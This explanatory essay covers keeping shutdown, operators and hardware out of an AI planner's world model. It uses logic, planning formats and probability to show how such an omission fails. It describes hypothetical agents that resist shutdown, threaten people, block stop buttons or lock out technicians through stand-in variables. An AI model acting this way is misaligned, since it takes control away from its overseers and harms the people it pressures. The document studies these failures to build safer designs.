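# Keeping hardware, operators and shutdown out of an AI planner's world model, and checking that they are absent

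## Planners, world models and the case for leaving things out

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose their actions by planning. A planner searches over possible actions and picks those whose predicted outcomes score best. A world model predicts the outcomes, and an objective gives each one a numerical score. In a simple navigation app, the world model is a road map with travel times, the objective favours early arrival, and the planner compares routes. The map doesn't include the phone that displays it, so the app never picks a route to save the phone's battery.

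Some designers of AI safety measures hope to use that blind spot by leaving three things out of a planner's world model: the hardware it runs on, its operators (the people who run, correct or shut down the system) and the possibility of shutdown. A planner that cannot represent these things should have no way to plan around them. There are several related ideas. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) gave that name to any limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system whose world model has no concept of "me".

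Models normally leave things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere does for weather forecasting. Leaving out shutdown for safety is different, because knowing about it would often improve the predictions, since a machine stops affecting the world once someone switches it off. This makes the omission harder to maintain than leaving out details that don't help prediction.

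In the standard setting that Zhu describes, the world is in a state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the next state is *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A reward function scores each step, and the planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. It computes that expectation from its own model of *p*, over the states that the model contains. If the real world also has a variable *z*, which records whether the machine is on or off, and the model leaves *z* out, the planner gives the same score to any two actions with the same predicted effect on *s*, whatever they do to *z*.

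### A chess program

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a planner of this type in full. Its world model is the chess "position", which has five items: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides who may castle), the last move (which decides whether an *en passant* capture is legal), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which decides when the game is a draw). Its objective is an evaluation function, *f*(*P*), that assigns a number to a position *P*. A queen counts for 9, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of available moves. The king counts for 200, so losing it outweighs everything else.

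The simplest version of the program tries each legal move, computes *f* for the resulting position and plays the move with the highest value. A deeper version assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that lowers *f* the most, and works backwards from those replies. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, and so plays the one worth +1. Shannon estimated some 10<sup>120</sup> possible continuations from the opening position, which is too many to search to the end of the game, so the program looks a few moves ahead and uses *f* to evaluate the positions it reaches.

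None of the five items describes the computer, its power supply or the person next to the switch. The opponent is included only as a source of replies. Being switched off is not a position, so no sequence of legal moves leads to it and *f* gives it no value. If someone goes to unplug the computer while the program is winning, the candidate moves and their scores don't change.

### MuZero, and what its good behaviour proves

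Shannon wrote his world model by hand, but MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned its own. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up this model. The first turns recent observations into a "hidden state", a list of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves look promising and who is likely to win. In board games, the planner uses these functions to simulate 800 lines of play before each move. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero had been given the rules.

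Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require MuZero's hidden state to match the true state of the board or anything else a person could name, so nobody can find out what it represents by reading a list, as one can with Shannon's five items. Confidence that MuZero has no notion of shutdown rests on its inputs, actions and training. For chess, the input is the last 100 board states, the only actions are moves, and the system is trained only to predict moves and results accurately.

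In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) uses MuZero as his example of an agent that poses no shutdown problem, because it does not know that humans could shut it down and could not prevent them from doing so. He contrasts it with an imagined agent called Robot, which knows about shutdown and can disable its own off-switch. The difference between MuZero's ignorance and its inability matters for the case for omission, because a program that can output only chess moves could not stop anyone from cutting its power even if its world model included the building's wiring diagram.

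The essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, from Human Progress, offers a rival explanation. It observes that no chess engine resists a reboot just before delivering mate, and attributes this to the engine's goal, which extends no further than one game or even one move. Chess programs thus lack the representation, the means and the lasting goal, so their record cannot show that leaving out the representation would be enough by itself. The system that omission has to make safe would have Robot's powers but, like MuZero, lack the representation, and chess offers no example of such a system.

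### Why a planner might resist shutdown

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it, and staying in operation is a means to almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play if it is off, so it should try to stay on. This reasoning doesn't depend on the machine fearing death or wanting power, and it applies equally to a machine that makes paperclips or runs errands. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". More computing power, money or energy would also help with most goals, so the same reasoning favours acquiring them.

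Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself, unless its designers took great care. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replies that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, and that tactics outside that space are unavailable to it by definition. The case for omission builds on this reply. The post accepts that the reply has a limit. If a military drone that can already identify and kill people is taught chess, it says, nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

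Omohundro describes a robot whose world model includes itself and the room, while his critic describes a program whose world model includes a board. Their real disagreement is about whether a narrow model stays narrow. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that sufficiently powerful systems would come to model themselves closely, because a system that understands its own workings can improve them, and that they would treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. But the systems in his argument can already represent changes to their own software as actions. He does not explain how a planner without that representation would acquire it, or why it would try to.

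In Thornley's basic setting, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent believes the probability of a press is *g* if it leaves the button alone, a lower value *f* if it tries prevention, and a higher value *h* if it tries to cause a press. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will choose prevention. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, as he stresses, and may be wrong. An agent whose world model contains no button and no pressed state has no such beliefs and no preference about whether the button is pressed, so the theorem does not apply to it.

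### The argument in four premises

The case for omission can now be set out step by step, with the main weakness of each step beside it.

1. The planner picks plans by their predicted outcomes. (Training can also instil habits that operate without any search.)
2. Predicted outcomes contain only what the world model represents. (A learned model may contain a stand-in, a variable or pattern that does the work of the omitted concept without bearing its name, as Yudkowsky warned.)
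3. So the planner picks no plan because it protects the hardware or evades the operators. (A plan may still do either of these things in the service of a goal that the model does represent.)
4. Systematic resistance to shutdown needs plans picked for that reason. (Blind selection among self-copying systems could produce resistance that no planner chose, a possibility that Human Progress concedes.)

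If all four conditions hold, a planner with the right omissions will not systematically resist shutdown, but it may still interfere with shutdown by accident. For example, a robot whose world model omits its off-switch might drive into the switch and break it, even though it has no reason to guard it.

MuZero illustrates the worry about habits. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still played Atari video games well when they cut the search to a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move to the trained network alone. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) adds that the learned model can become less accurate as play departs from its training data, and that the network's own suggestions keep the search close to familiar play. Removing those suggestions generally harmed planning more with the learned model than with a perfect one. Even in a textbook planner, then, much of the behaviour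 comes from trained habit. This is harmless in MuZero, whose habits come entirely from games. But a robot trained on recordings in which machines dodge people reaching for the switch could learn to dodge out of habit, and leaving things out of its world model would not remove that habit.

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, turned much the same argument into a design. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives an agent two descriptions of the world. In the "learning world", which stands for reality, pressing the stop button puts the agent into a stopped mode, and from then on it does nothing. The "planning world" has no such mode, so people can press the button there without affecting what the agent can do next. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Since pressing the button doesn't limit the agent in the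 planning world, the agent has no direct incentive to prevent it.

Holtman then shows how an indirect incentive can arise. Suppose the objective rewards paperclips and the planning world contains a realistic model of people. The planner may find that it can get more paperclips by threatening people until they help, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button, because people who believe they can stop the machine are less likely to give in. The model omits the button's effect on the machine, but the button still matters because of what people believe about it. Omitting the effect of shutdown while keeping the operators can therefore still give the planner a reason to block the button, which the design was meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to leave out the operators too, though a planner that cannot represent people will be of little use for any task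 that involves them.

He also lists a remaining failure in which the agent could damage the stop mechanism through a wrong prediction or a random exploratory action. He doubts that any technique can provably eliminate these risks, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms on any powerful agent.

### Where the world model is kept

Omission is easiest to enforce and check when the world model is a separate component that people can read. For example, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025), a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) translates the rules of a game into a Python program, and a conventional search algorithm then plans with that program. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program must provide functions that apply an action, list the legal actions,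 identify the player to move, return the rewards and report what each player can observe. An inspector can read the code line by line and confirm that no variable refers to a server or a power switch. MuZero's world model is also a separate component, but its contents are unlabelled numbers, so an inspector cannot tell what they represent just by reading them.

A language-model agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs over many steps. It usually has no separate world model, and its knowledge of cause and effect is spread through the same network that chooses its actions. Zhu explains that the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word also indirectly teaches the network to predict what actions lead to. That text also contains a lot about computers and the people who switch them off.

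A designer cannot keep a general agent ignorant of its surroundings just by building it without an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to perform well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's choices, and the recovered model is more accurate for more capable agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, although randomness in the choices makes the recovered model less accurate. The theorems concern the environment that the agent's goals depend on, so they do not imply that every capable agent has a model of its own hardware.

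Current frontier agents reason about the systems that test them. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* gives examples of how Google's Gemini behaves when it is aware of an evaluation. Leaving hardware, operators and shutdown out of the world model is therefore a proposal for building systems that differ from current ones.

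## What it means for a model to lack a concept

Imagine a planner that schedules computing jobs on a single server. Its objective rewards completed jobs, the server has an off switch, and the designer wants to leave the switch out of the world model. That could mean at least six things:

1. The model has no word for the switch.
2. The model has no variable for the switch's state.
3. The variables that remain do not settle whether the server is on.
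4. The variables that remain carry no statistical information about the switch, so they do not even make one state more likely than the other.
5. The model represents the switch, but the planner never uses that part of the model to choose plans.
6. The model represents the switch and treats switching off as impossible.

Removing only the word for a concept is the weakest way to remove the concept from a model. A program could store the state of the off switch under the name P17, and an inspector who searched the code for "switch", "power" or "shutdown" would find nothing. The planner would still make the same predictions, because a valid argument stays valid when one symbol replaces another throughout (ten Cate and Comer, *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, 2025).

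Removing a variable from a model may not remove the information it carried. A detailed simulation of the server room might track the voltage on every wire and have no variable for "on", yet the voltages determine whether the server is on. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. One kind of fact supervenes on another if two situations that match in the second kind must also match in the first. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) discusses a standard example, the view that a person's mental states supervene on their physical states. If whether the server is on supervenes on the variables that remain, the model still contains enough information to determine it after its own variable is deleted.

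### Epistemic exclusion and stand-ins

An epistemic exclusion, in Yudkowsky's sense, may keep a part of reality out of the AI's models completely, or may only confine the AI to a class of models that cannot be fully accurate about that part. The excluded part can be mathematical or physical. For the exclusion to be "reflectively stable", the AI must also not want to model the excluded part. Otherwise, an AI that can modify itself might remove the limit.

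He illustrates the difficulty with an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement, which it knows nothing about and does not try to learn. Most facts are linked to many others. A freezer in the basement affects the electricity bill, and a wine collection affects what its owner buys. An AI that predicts the bills and purchases accurately would probably build something that plays the role of a model of the basement, even if it is not technically one. This is the stand-in problem, and it arises from the ordinary pursuit of accuracy, without any intent to get around the exclusion.

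His other example is a good mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is a prime number. Casting out nines, an old method of checking sums by adding up digits, shows that 333 is not prime, because its digits add up to 9 and so 9 divides it. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) also shows this, since the product is 333. Both methods are useful for many other numbers, so the designer must either damage the mathematician's arithmetic or make an exception for 333. The exception would have to recognise 333 in every form, including 9 × 37, which would require working out that product.

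The two examples fail in different ways. Only evidence can reveal what is in a basement, so a designer could at least try to withhold it. The factors of 333 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so withholding data will not hide them from a system that has the rules. An off switch resembles both examples. A system needs evidence to know the switch's current state, but if it understands electrical machines, it can work out that a server needs power and that someone could cut it.

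Yudkowsky concedes that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough. People usually want an exclusion for a practical purpose, which may not require both zero accuracy about the excluded subject and the best possible accuracy about everything else. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion in a reflectively stable way.

### The behaviorist genie

One proposed use of epistemic exclusion is to limit how an AI models people. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that is allowed to model minds only through an approved class of models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind. Such a system could be excellent with materials and machines,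 and it might predict that technicians arrive at nine, but it could not work out how to talk one of them out of a decision.

The hoped-for benefits include protection against an AI manipulating its programmers or simulating people in so much detail that the simulations are themselves sapient. Limits on the system's ability to model its own mind would also make self-improvement harder.

Arbital describes two designs. In the first, the system may modify itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and passes that problem to the approved models. This requires a reliable way to tell whenever the system is modelling a person, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans", and that includes most of what happens in a workplace. In the second, the system cannot improve itself and runs only known algorithms, and human monitors must approve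 each new subject before the system models it. The monitors could not keep up if the system tried to start on a new area of human modelling every second.

According to the same entry, excluding distant alien civilisations should cause much less trouble. Nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the model. How hard a thing is to exclude thus depends on how much else in the model is tied to it. A server's power supply is hard to exclude because every job depends on it.

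In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons to doubt that the idea will matter. He would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He wrote that such a fault would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably cause harm in some other way.

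Christiano's second point also applies to the off switch. If a planner would resist shutdown as soon as it learned that shutdown was possible, its objective is already dangerous, and leaving shutdown out of its world model only delays the danger. This is a good argument against relying on omission alone, but a weaker one against using omission as one safeguard among several. Arbital's proposal is closer to the latter, since according to the entry, most of the work on corrigibility (making an AI accept correction) would remain.

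### When the remaining terms define the missing one

Logic gives an exact test of whether deleting a term removes anything. A theory is a set of axioms, and an interpretation of it assigns meanings to its terms so that every axiom is true. A term is *explicitly definable* from certain other terms if the theory implies that it is equivalent to a formula containing only those terms. It is *implicitly definable* from them if any two interpretations that agree on those terms also agree on it.

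Ten Cate and Comer illustrate this with a theory about height. The theory implies that a person is the tallest if and only if nobody is taller, so "taller than" defines "tallest", but "tallest" does not define "taller than". Two interpretations with the same three people show why. In the first, Ann is taller than Bea, who is taller than Cal. In the second, Ann is taller than Cal, who is taller than Bea. Ann is the tallest in both, so the interpretations agree on "tallest" and differ on "taller than". A formula containing only "tallest" would give the same results in both, so no such formula can define "taller than".

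This way of proving that a term is undefinable is Padoa's method, which nLab's *Beth definability theorem* traces to Alessandro Padoa in 1900. Evert Willem Beth proved in 1953 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", a pair of interpretations like the one above exists for every undefinable term. Equivalently, if the other terms fix a term's interpretation, the term can be defined using only them.

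The proof shows where the definition comes from. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) gives it for the simpler logic of whole sentences. Let *T* be the theory and *p* the term to delete. Let *T*′ be a copy of *T* that renames only the terms outside the retained vocabulary, including *p*, which becomes *p*′. If the retained terms fix *p*, then *T* and *T*′ together imply that *p* and *p*′ have the same truth value, so "*T* and *p*" implies "if *T*′, then *p*′".

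By Craig's interpolation theorem, there is a formula *χ* such that the first of these statements implies *χ* and *χ* implies the second. *χ* contains only terms that the two statements share, which are retained terms. By the first implication, *T* implies "if *p*, then *χ*". By the second, once we change the new names back to the old ones, *T* implies "if *χ*, then *p*". So *χ* defines *p* in the retained vocabulary, which means that a deleted term always has an exact stand-in when the retained terms fix it.

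### The server as a worked example

Suppose the scheduling theory contains the axiom "jobs complete if and only if the server is on". Any two interpretations that agree about whether jobs complete must agree about whether the server is on, so "jobs complete" defines "server on". Koopmann and colleagues use an axiom of this form as their simplest example.

Suppose we delete the term "server on" and put "jobs complete" wherever it stood. The axiom becomes "jobs complete if and only if jobs complete", which is trivially true. But if the theory also had a rule that the server goes off if a technician enters the room and pulls the plug, that rule becomes "if a technician enters the room and pulls the plug, jobs do not complete". Deleting the term therefore leaves a planner that aims to complete jobs with exactly the same reason to lock the door.

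Without the axiom, and with no other rule that connects the server to the jobs, the theory allows two interpretations. Jobs complete in both, but the server is on in one and off in the other. Because the interpretations agree on "jobs complete" and differ on "server on", "server on" is undefinable by Padoa's method. If the theory also has terms for deadlines and queue lengths, these can take the same values in both interpretations. The theory now leaves out a true statement about computers, since a real server cannot complete jobs while it is off.

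A computer can run this test on much larger theories. *Arjun* (2021) describes a method that copies the formula, giving new names to the variables outside the retained set, and then uses a satisfiability solver (a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true) to check whether the term can have different values in the original and the copy. If it cannot, the retained variables define it. The solver can run out of time on hard cases, and one procedure in *Arjun* then treats the term as undefined. That is harmless there, because the aim is to find a small set of variables that determines the rest, and a mistake only makes the set larger than necessary. In a safety check, the same rule would certify that a concept is absent when nobody had shown that it was.

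A safety check should also require the pair of interpretations, because a failed search for a definition is not enough. Beth's theorem allows infinite interpretations. If only finite ones are allowed, as seems natural for a building full of machines, the other terms can determine a term that no first-order formula defines. Ten Cate and Comer's example uses tree diagrams in which every branch splits in two until all branches end at the same depth. The structure of each tree determines whether that depth is even or odd, but no first-order formula about the tree's links and lines of descent can express which it is.

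Even where a definition exists, it may be enormous. Van Benthem observes that a reduction matters to people only if they can grasp and manipulate it, and Koopmann and colleagues report that no known method guarantees a formula of less than exponential size. But in the server example, rewarding completed jobs gives the planner a reason to keep the power on, even if it lacks the computing power to use such a definition and doesn't know that "jobs complete" defines anything.

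### Terms that are undefinable but easy to guess

The axiom "jobs complete if and only if the server is on" is too strong for a real server, since jobs sometimes fail while the power is on. Replacing it with the weaker axiom "if jobs complete, the server is on" makes "server on" undefinable, because the theory then allows two interpretations in which no jobs complete, one with the server on and one with it off.

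The job records still carry a lot of information about the server. Suppose the server is on 90% of the time, and a job completes 95% of the time when it is on and never when it is off. A completed job proves the server is on. A failed job lowers the probability that it is on from 90% to about 31%. Undefinability rules out only an exact substitute for the server's state, so a planner that works with probabilities can still make good use of an approximate one.

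Van Benthem describes a spectrum from functional dependence, where some variables leave only one possible value for another, through correlation, to independence, where they place no constraint on it. He suggests that independence might serve as a kind of "unlearnability". A model that contains no statistical information about the switch is at the independence end, while a model in which the switch is merely undefinable may be only slightly removed from dependence.

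*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) offers another way to measure how far a system is from having a concept, by how much information it still needs from outside before it can represent that concept. The paper considers programs that display the text of *The Hobbit* if the user clicks buttons in the right order. One needs about 57 bits from the user and another about 36,316. By this measure, a scheduling model that already represents doors, technicians and unexplained job failures is close to having the concept of an off switch, and Shannon's chess program is very far from it.

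### Switches that are present but ignored, or ruled out

The last two items on the list are attempts to make the switch harmless while leaving it in the model. Holtman's design is an example of the first of these. Its agent has a correct model of what the stop button does, but plans in a world where pressing the button does not stop the agent.

Work on language models also distinguishes having information from using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. One is that a pattern inside a system represents a feature only if the system uses the pattern's information about that feature to perform its task. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France even if the model only stores that information and doesn't believe it. So a system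 might contain information about its off switch without using that information or having any beliefs about the switch.

Harding's criterion is relative to a task, so showing that a model doesn't use certain information in one task doesn't show that it won't use it in another. A scheduler that doesn't use the power records to sort overnight jobs may use them when asked to reduce downtime. Even within one task, a planner can leave the variable for the switch unused and still rely on the fact that jobs fail more often when the server room is open. It then uses information about the switch without using the part of the model that a designer would think to cut off.

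The other approach is to build in the belief that the server cannot go off. In Thornley's setting, an agent that assigns zero probability to a button press, however it acts, gains nothing by preventing one. If "the server is on" is an axiom, the term is equivalent to "true" and can be defined without using any other terms. A term can therefore be definable and carry no information, which is another reason not to measure absence by definability alone.

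A built-in false belief is hard to maintain in a system that learns. Suppose a planner that reasons by strict logic has "the server is on" as an axiom and then accepts a report that the server was off. Its theory now contains a contradiction, so it can prove any statement, including that any given plan will succeed. A planner that reasons with probabilities avoids the contradiction, but if it gives zero probability to the server being off, updating on evidence can never raise that probability. It must then explain the jobs lost when the server was off in some other way. It may learn that jobs fail when technicians visit, which gives it a reason to keep technicians out.

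Checking that a learned model treats shutdown as impossible would also be difficult. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found activity inside a language model that separates coherent from incoherent statements before the model classifies them. But the model often labelled different kinds of incoherence "paradox", and the paper suggests that the activity may reflect a general sense that a sentence is hard to read in the ordinary way. Similar activity in response to "the server is off" would therefore not prove that the model treats this as impossible.

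### What the case for omission needs

The case for omission requires that at least the outcomes the objective scores carry no statistical information about the omitted concept. In the server example, suppose that bolting the server-room door keeps the server on all the time. Jobs then complete 95% of the time with the door bolted and 90% × 95% = 85.5% of the time with it open. A model trained on past records could learn both figures without any word or variable for the switch, which would remain undefinable. The planner would still bolt the door, because doing so raises the completion rate by 9.5 percentage points. It would then be using the door as a stand-in for the switch to protect the server's power, which the omission was supposed to prevent.

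The missing condition is easy to state. Let *X* be the outcome that the objective scores, *a* an action and *s* the state of the switch. The forecast for an action is an average over the two states:

*p*(*X* | *a*) = *p*(on | *a*) × *p*(*X* | *a*, on) + *p*(off | *a*) × *p*(*X* | *a*, off)

If *X* is equally likely with the switch on or off, the two forecasts on the right are equal. The probabilities of "on" and "off" add up to 1, so they drop out of the sum, and no action can improve its score by changing the state of the switch. Chess meets this condition automatically, because the position after a legal move is the same whether or not the computer has power. The condition covers only the switch. Holtman's paperclip agent blocked its stop button because of what people believed about it, so a designer would need a similar condition for the operators.

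Job completion depends on power, so a scheduling model can meet the condition only if it is deliberately made inaccurate. It would have to forecast 95% with the door open, when the true figure is 85.5%. Training a model to predict accurately penalizes this kind of error.

Yudkowsky's concession makes the requirement less strict. Suppose bolting the door carries a penalty for the planner equal to two percentage points of completed jobs. If the model wrongly predicts a benefit of one point, the planner leaves the door open, even though the model still contains some information about the switch. How much information is tolerable therefore depends on the penalty for interfering, and the same model would become unsafe if someone fitted a bolt that the planner could use without a penalty.

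## Hand-written ontologies with a closed vocabulary

Training a model to predict accurately tends to make it pick up information about the off switch. By contrast, whoever writes a model by hand chooses its ontology (the kinds of things, properties and relations it can represent), and whatever they leave out stays out until somebody edits the file. Classical planning, a branch of AI that grew out of robot research around 1970, uses hand-written models.

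### How a classical planner describes its world

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was a program that planned the actions of a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) represented the robot's world as a set of logical statements. For instance, AT(B1, a) means that box B1 is at place a, and ATR(a) means that the robot is there. AT and ATR are predicates, which are terms for properties and relations.

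An operator describes one kind of action by its name, preconditions and effects. The operator for driving from a to b has the precondition that the robot is at a. Its effects are a delete list, which removes ATR(a), and an add list, which inserts ATR(b). The program plans by searching for a sequence of operators that turns the initial statements into a set from which it can prove the goal.

An earlier system needed an axiom for everything an action didn't change, such as the positions of boxes while the robot drives. Nilsson and Fikes dropped these axioms and let every statement that an operator doesn't mention carry over unchanged. If the vocabulary has no term for power, whoever writes the operators describes what each action does on a running machine, and the planner predicts the outcome of every plan as though the machine will keep running. Because the planner needs no statement that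 the power is on, it has no such statement to keep true.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) gave this kind of model a shared notation for a planning competition in 1998. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) explain in its manual, *PDDL*, that the language should express the "physics" of a domain and give no advice about how to solve problems in it. In a PDDL file, the modeller declares the predicates, then uses them to define each action's preconditions and effects. A separate problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

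The search can only reach states described in this vocabulary. The initial state contains only declared predicates applied to listed objects, and an action can only make statements of that form true or false, so every later state also contains only such statements. A faster computer would search these states more quickly but would not find any new kind of state.

However, a PDDL domain can extend other domains, inheriting their types, constants, actions, axioms and permanent facts, so an inspector has to read those domains' files too. One of them could contain an action that involves a switch, even if the first file never mentions one.

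The manual's example shows how a plan can affect things outside the vocabulary. Someone wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office and a paycheck at home, but the paycheck is in the briefcase. The action of moving the briefcase is defined to move everything inside it too, so the planner has to take the paycheck out first. Without the predicate for being inside the briefcase, the planner would have no reason to remove the paycheck, which would end up at the office. A planner whose vocabulary omits its off switch could likewise affect the switch by accident.

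### A warehouse with 45 states

Suppose a warehouse has three locations, A, B and C, two boxes, and a robot that can carry one box at a time. The robot can be at any of the three locations. If both boxes are on the floor, there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to place them. If the robot is carrying one, there are two choices of box and three locations for the other, which makes 2 × 3 = 6. The model therefore has 3 × (9 + 6) = 45 states.

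The robot can drive, pick up a box or put one down. From each of the 45 states it can drive to two other locations, which gives 90 transitions between states. Picking up a box adds 18 more, and putting one down adds another 18. One person could print all 45 states and 126 transitions and check in an afternoon that none of them involves electricity or a human.

Adding two true-or-false facts, "powered" and "switch covered", raises the number of states to 45 × 4 = 180. Suppose the model also has an action that covers the switch, and power is a precondition of every action. Covering the switch still doesn't help the planner reach its goal, because only the robot's own actions change anything in a classical model, and none of them cuts the power. It would just make the plan longer.

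Adding an outside event to the model, which requires extending the classical format, can make covering the switch part of the best plan. Suppose that before each action there is a 5% chance that someone presses the switch, which cuts the power unless the switch is covered. The robot starts at A, both boxes are at B, and the goal is to have both at C. The shortest plan takes eight actions: drive to B, pick up a box, drive to C, put it down, and do the same for the second box. It succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. If the robot can first cover the switch from where it stands, only a press before that action can stop it, and the probability rises to 95%, so a planner that maximises its chance of success will cover the switch.

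The 45-state model cannot represent that comparison. It also meets the condition from the previous section, that the scored outcome must carry no information about the switch, because the author described every action's effects without reference to power. If the switch is on the wall at C, the robot may still block it with boxes, but the planner gives a plan no extra credit for blocking it.

An author can undo this by taking numbers from operating records. Suppose deliveries in the logs fail less often when a box already stands against the wall at C, because the box hides the switch. If the author enters one failure rate for states with a box at C and another for the rest, the planner can reduce expected failures by putting a box there early. The model would still have 45 states, and none of them would include the switch.

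Larger models soon have too many states to read. The warehouse with ten boxes has 767,637 states, but it needs the same three predicates (where the robot is, where each box is and what the robot is carrying) and the same three kinds of action. The inspector can read these definitions instead, and must also ask where every number in them came from.

### Forgetting a term

The warehouse model is easy to keep clean because its author started from nothing. A designer who starts from a large existing theory needs a way to take a term out without damaging the rest. Logicians call this operation forgetting, and its oldest version comes from George Boole in 1854. To forget a statement *p* in a formula *φ*, replace *p* with "true" throughout, then replace it with "false" throughout, and join the two results with "or":

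forget(*φ*, *p*) = *φ*[*p* := true] or *φ*[*p* := false]

For example, a theory might have two rules: if a technician pulls the plug, the server goes off, and if the server goes off, jobs stop. Forgetting "the server goes off" means replacing it with "true" in one copy of the theory and "false" in another, then joining the two copies with "or". In the first copy, the first rule becomes trivial and the second becomes "jobs stop". In the second copy, the second rule becomes trivial and the first becomes "no technician pulls the plug". The result is "no technician pulls the plug, or jobs stop", which is equivalent to "if a technician pulls the plug, jobs stop". This rule no longer mentions the server, but it still gives the planner a reason to keep the technician out.

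Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, makes this the general definition of forgetting. Forgetting a term leaves all the consequences of the theory that can be stated without it. Any earlier conclusion about technicians and jobs therefore still follows, even if its proof used facts about the server.

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended forgetting to predicates in 1994. As Delgrande recounts, their version replaces the predicate *P* with a variable *X* and puts "there is some *X*" in front of the theory. For the server, the result amounts to "there is some condition *X* such that pulling the plug brings about *X*, and *X* stops the jobs". *X* is the kind of stand-in that Yudkowsky warned about. Ordinary first-order logic also cannot always express the result.

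Eiter and Kern-Isberner write in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective* that forgetting should remove the ability to express information about a domain without losing the information itself. This requirement is unsuitable for hiding shutdown from a planner, because the designer wants the information removed.

Eiter and Kern-Isberner distinguish forgetting a term from giving up a belief, which is called contraction. Forgetting "white wine" would remove all mention of it from a theory about food, while contraction could keep the term and remove the belief that white wine goes well with fish. Contraction could also remove "if a technician pulls the plug, jobs stop", but it would have to remove at least one of the two rules as well, because together they imply this statement. The designer would also need to list every such statement in advance,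 including those about tripped breakers, floods and unpaid electricity bills.

A cruder method is to delete every rule that mentions the server going off. In this example, that removes both rules, and with them the link between the technician and the jobs. This works better than forgetting for omission, but has no guarantee. It may remove rules that the task needs, and it leaves in place any rule that links technicians directly to lost jobs.

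### What forgetting costs in a large ontology

Description logics are restricted logics for defining categories and the relations between them, and people use them to write very large ontologies. The result of forgetting terms in such an ontology is called a uniform interpolant, a finite theory that contains none of the forgotten terms and has the same consequences as the original in the remaining ones. In *Forgetting and uniform interpolation in large-scale description logic terminologies*, Konev, Walther and Wolter distinguish three kinds of consequence that a designer may want to preserve: which categories fall under which, which individuals belong to a category, and the answers to database queries. An interpolant that preserves the first kind may fail to preserve the others.

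The surviving consequences can be indirect. In an example from Konev and colleagues, a university is defined as an institution for both research and education, every school is an institution for education, and anything from which a person has a PhD is an institution for research. After both kinds of institution are forgotten, the theory still implies that a school from which someone has a PhD is a university. That rule is not written in the original, and an author who only deleted the two terms would be unlikely to notice it. They suggest using forgetting to expose hidden relations between the remaining terms. A safety designer could forget "off switch" and check the result for rules that reward interference.

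Sometimes no interpolant exists. Suppose every elephant is a mammal and every mammal has a mother who is a mammal. Without the term "mammal", the theory must state that every elephant has a mother, that this mother has a mother, and so on forever. No finite set of first-order axioms in the remaining terms can express the whole series. In *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics*, Lutz and Wolter show how hard it is to decide whether an interpolant exists in ALC, a more expressive description logic, and how to compute one when it does.

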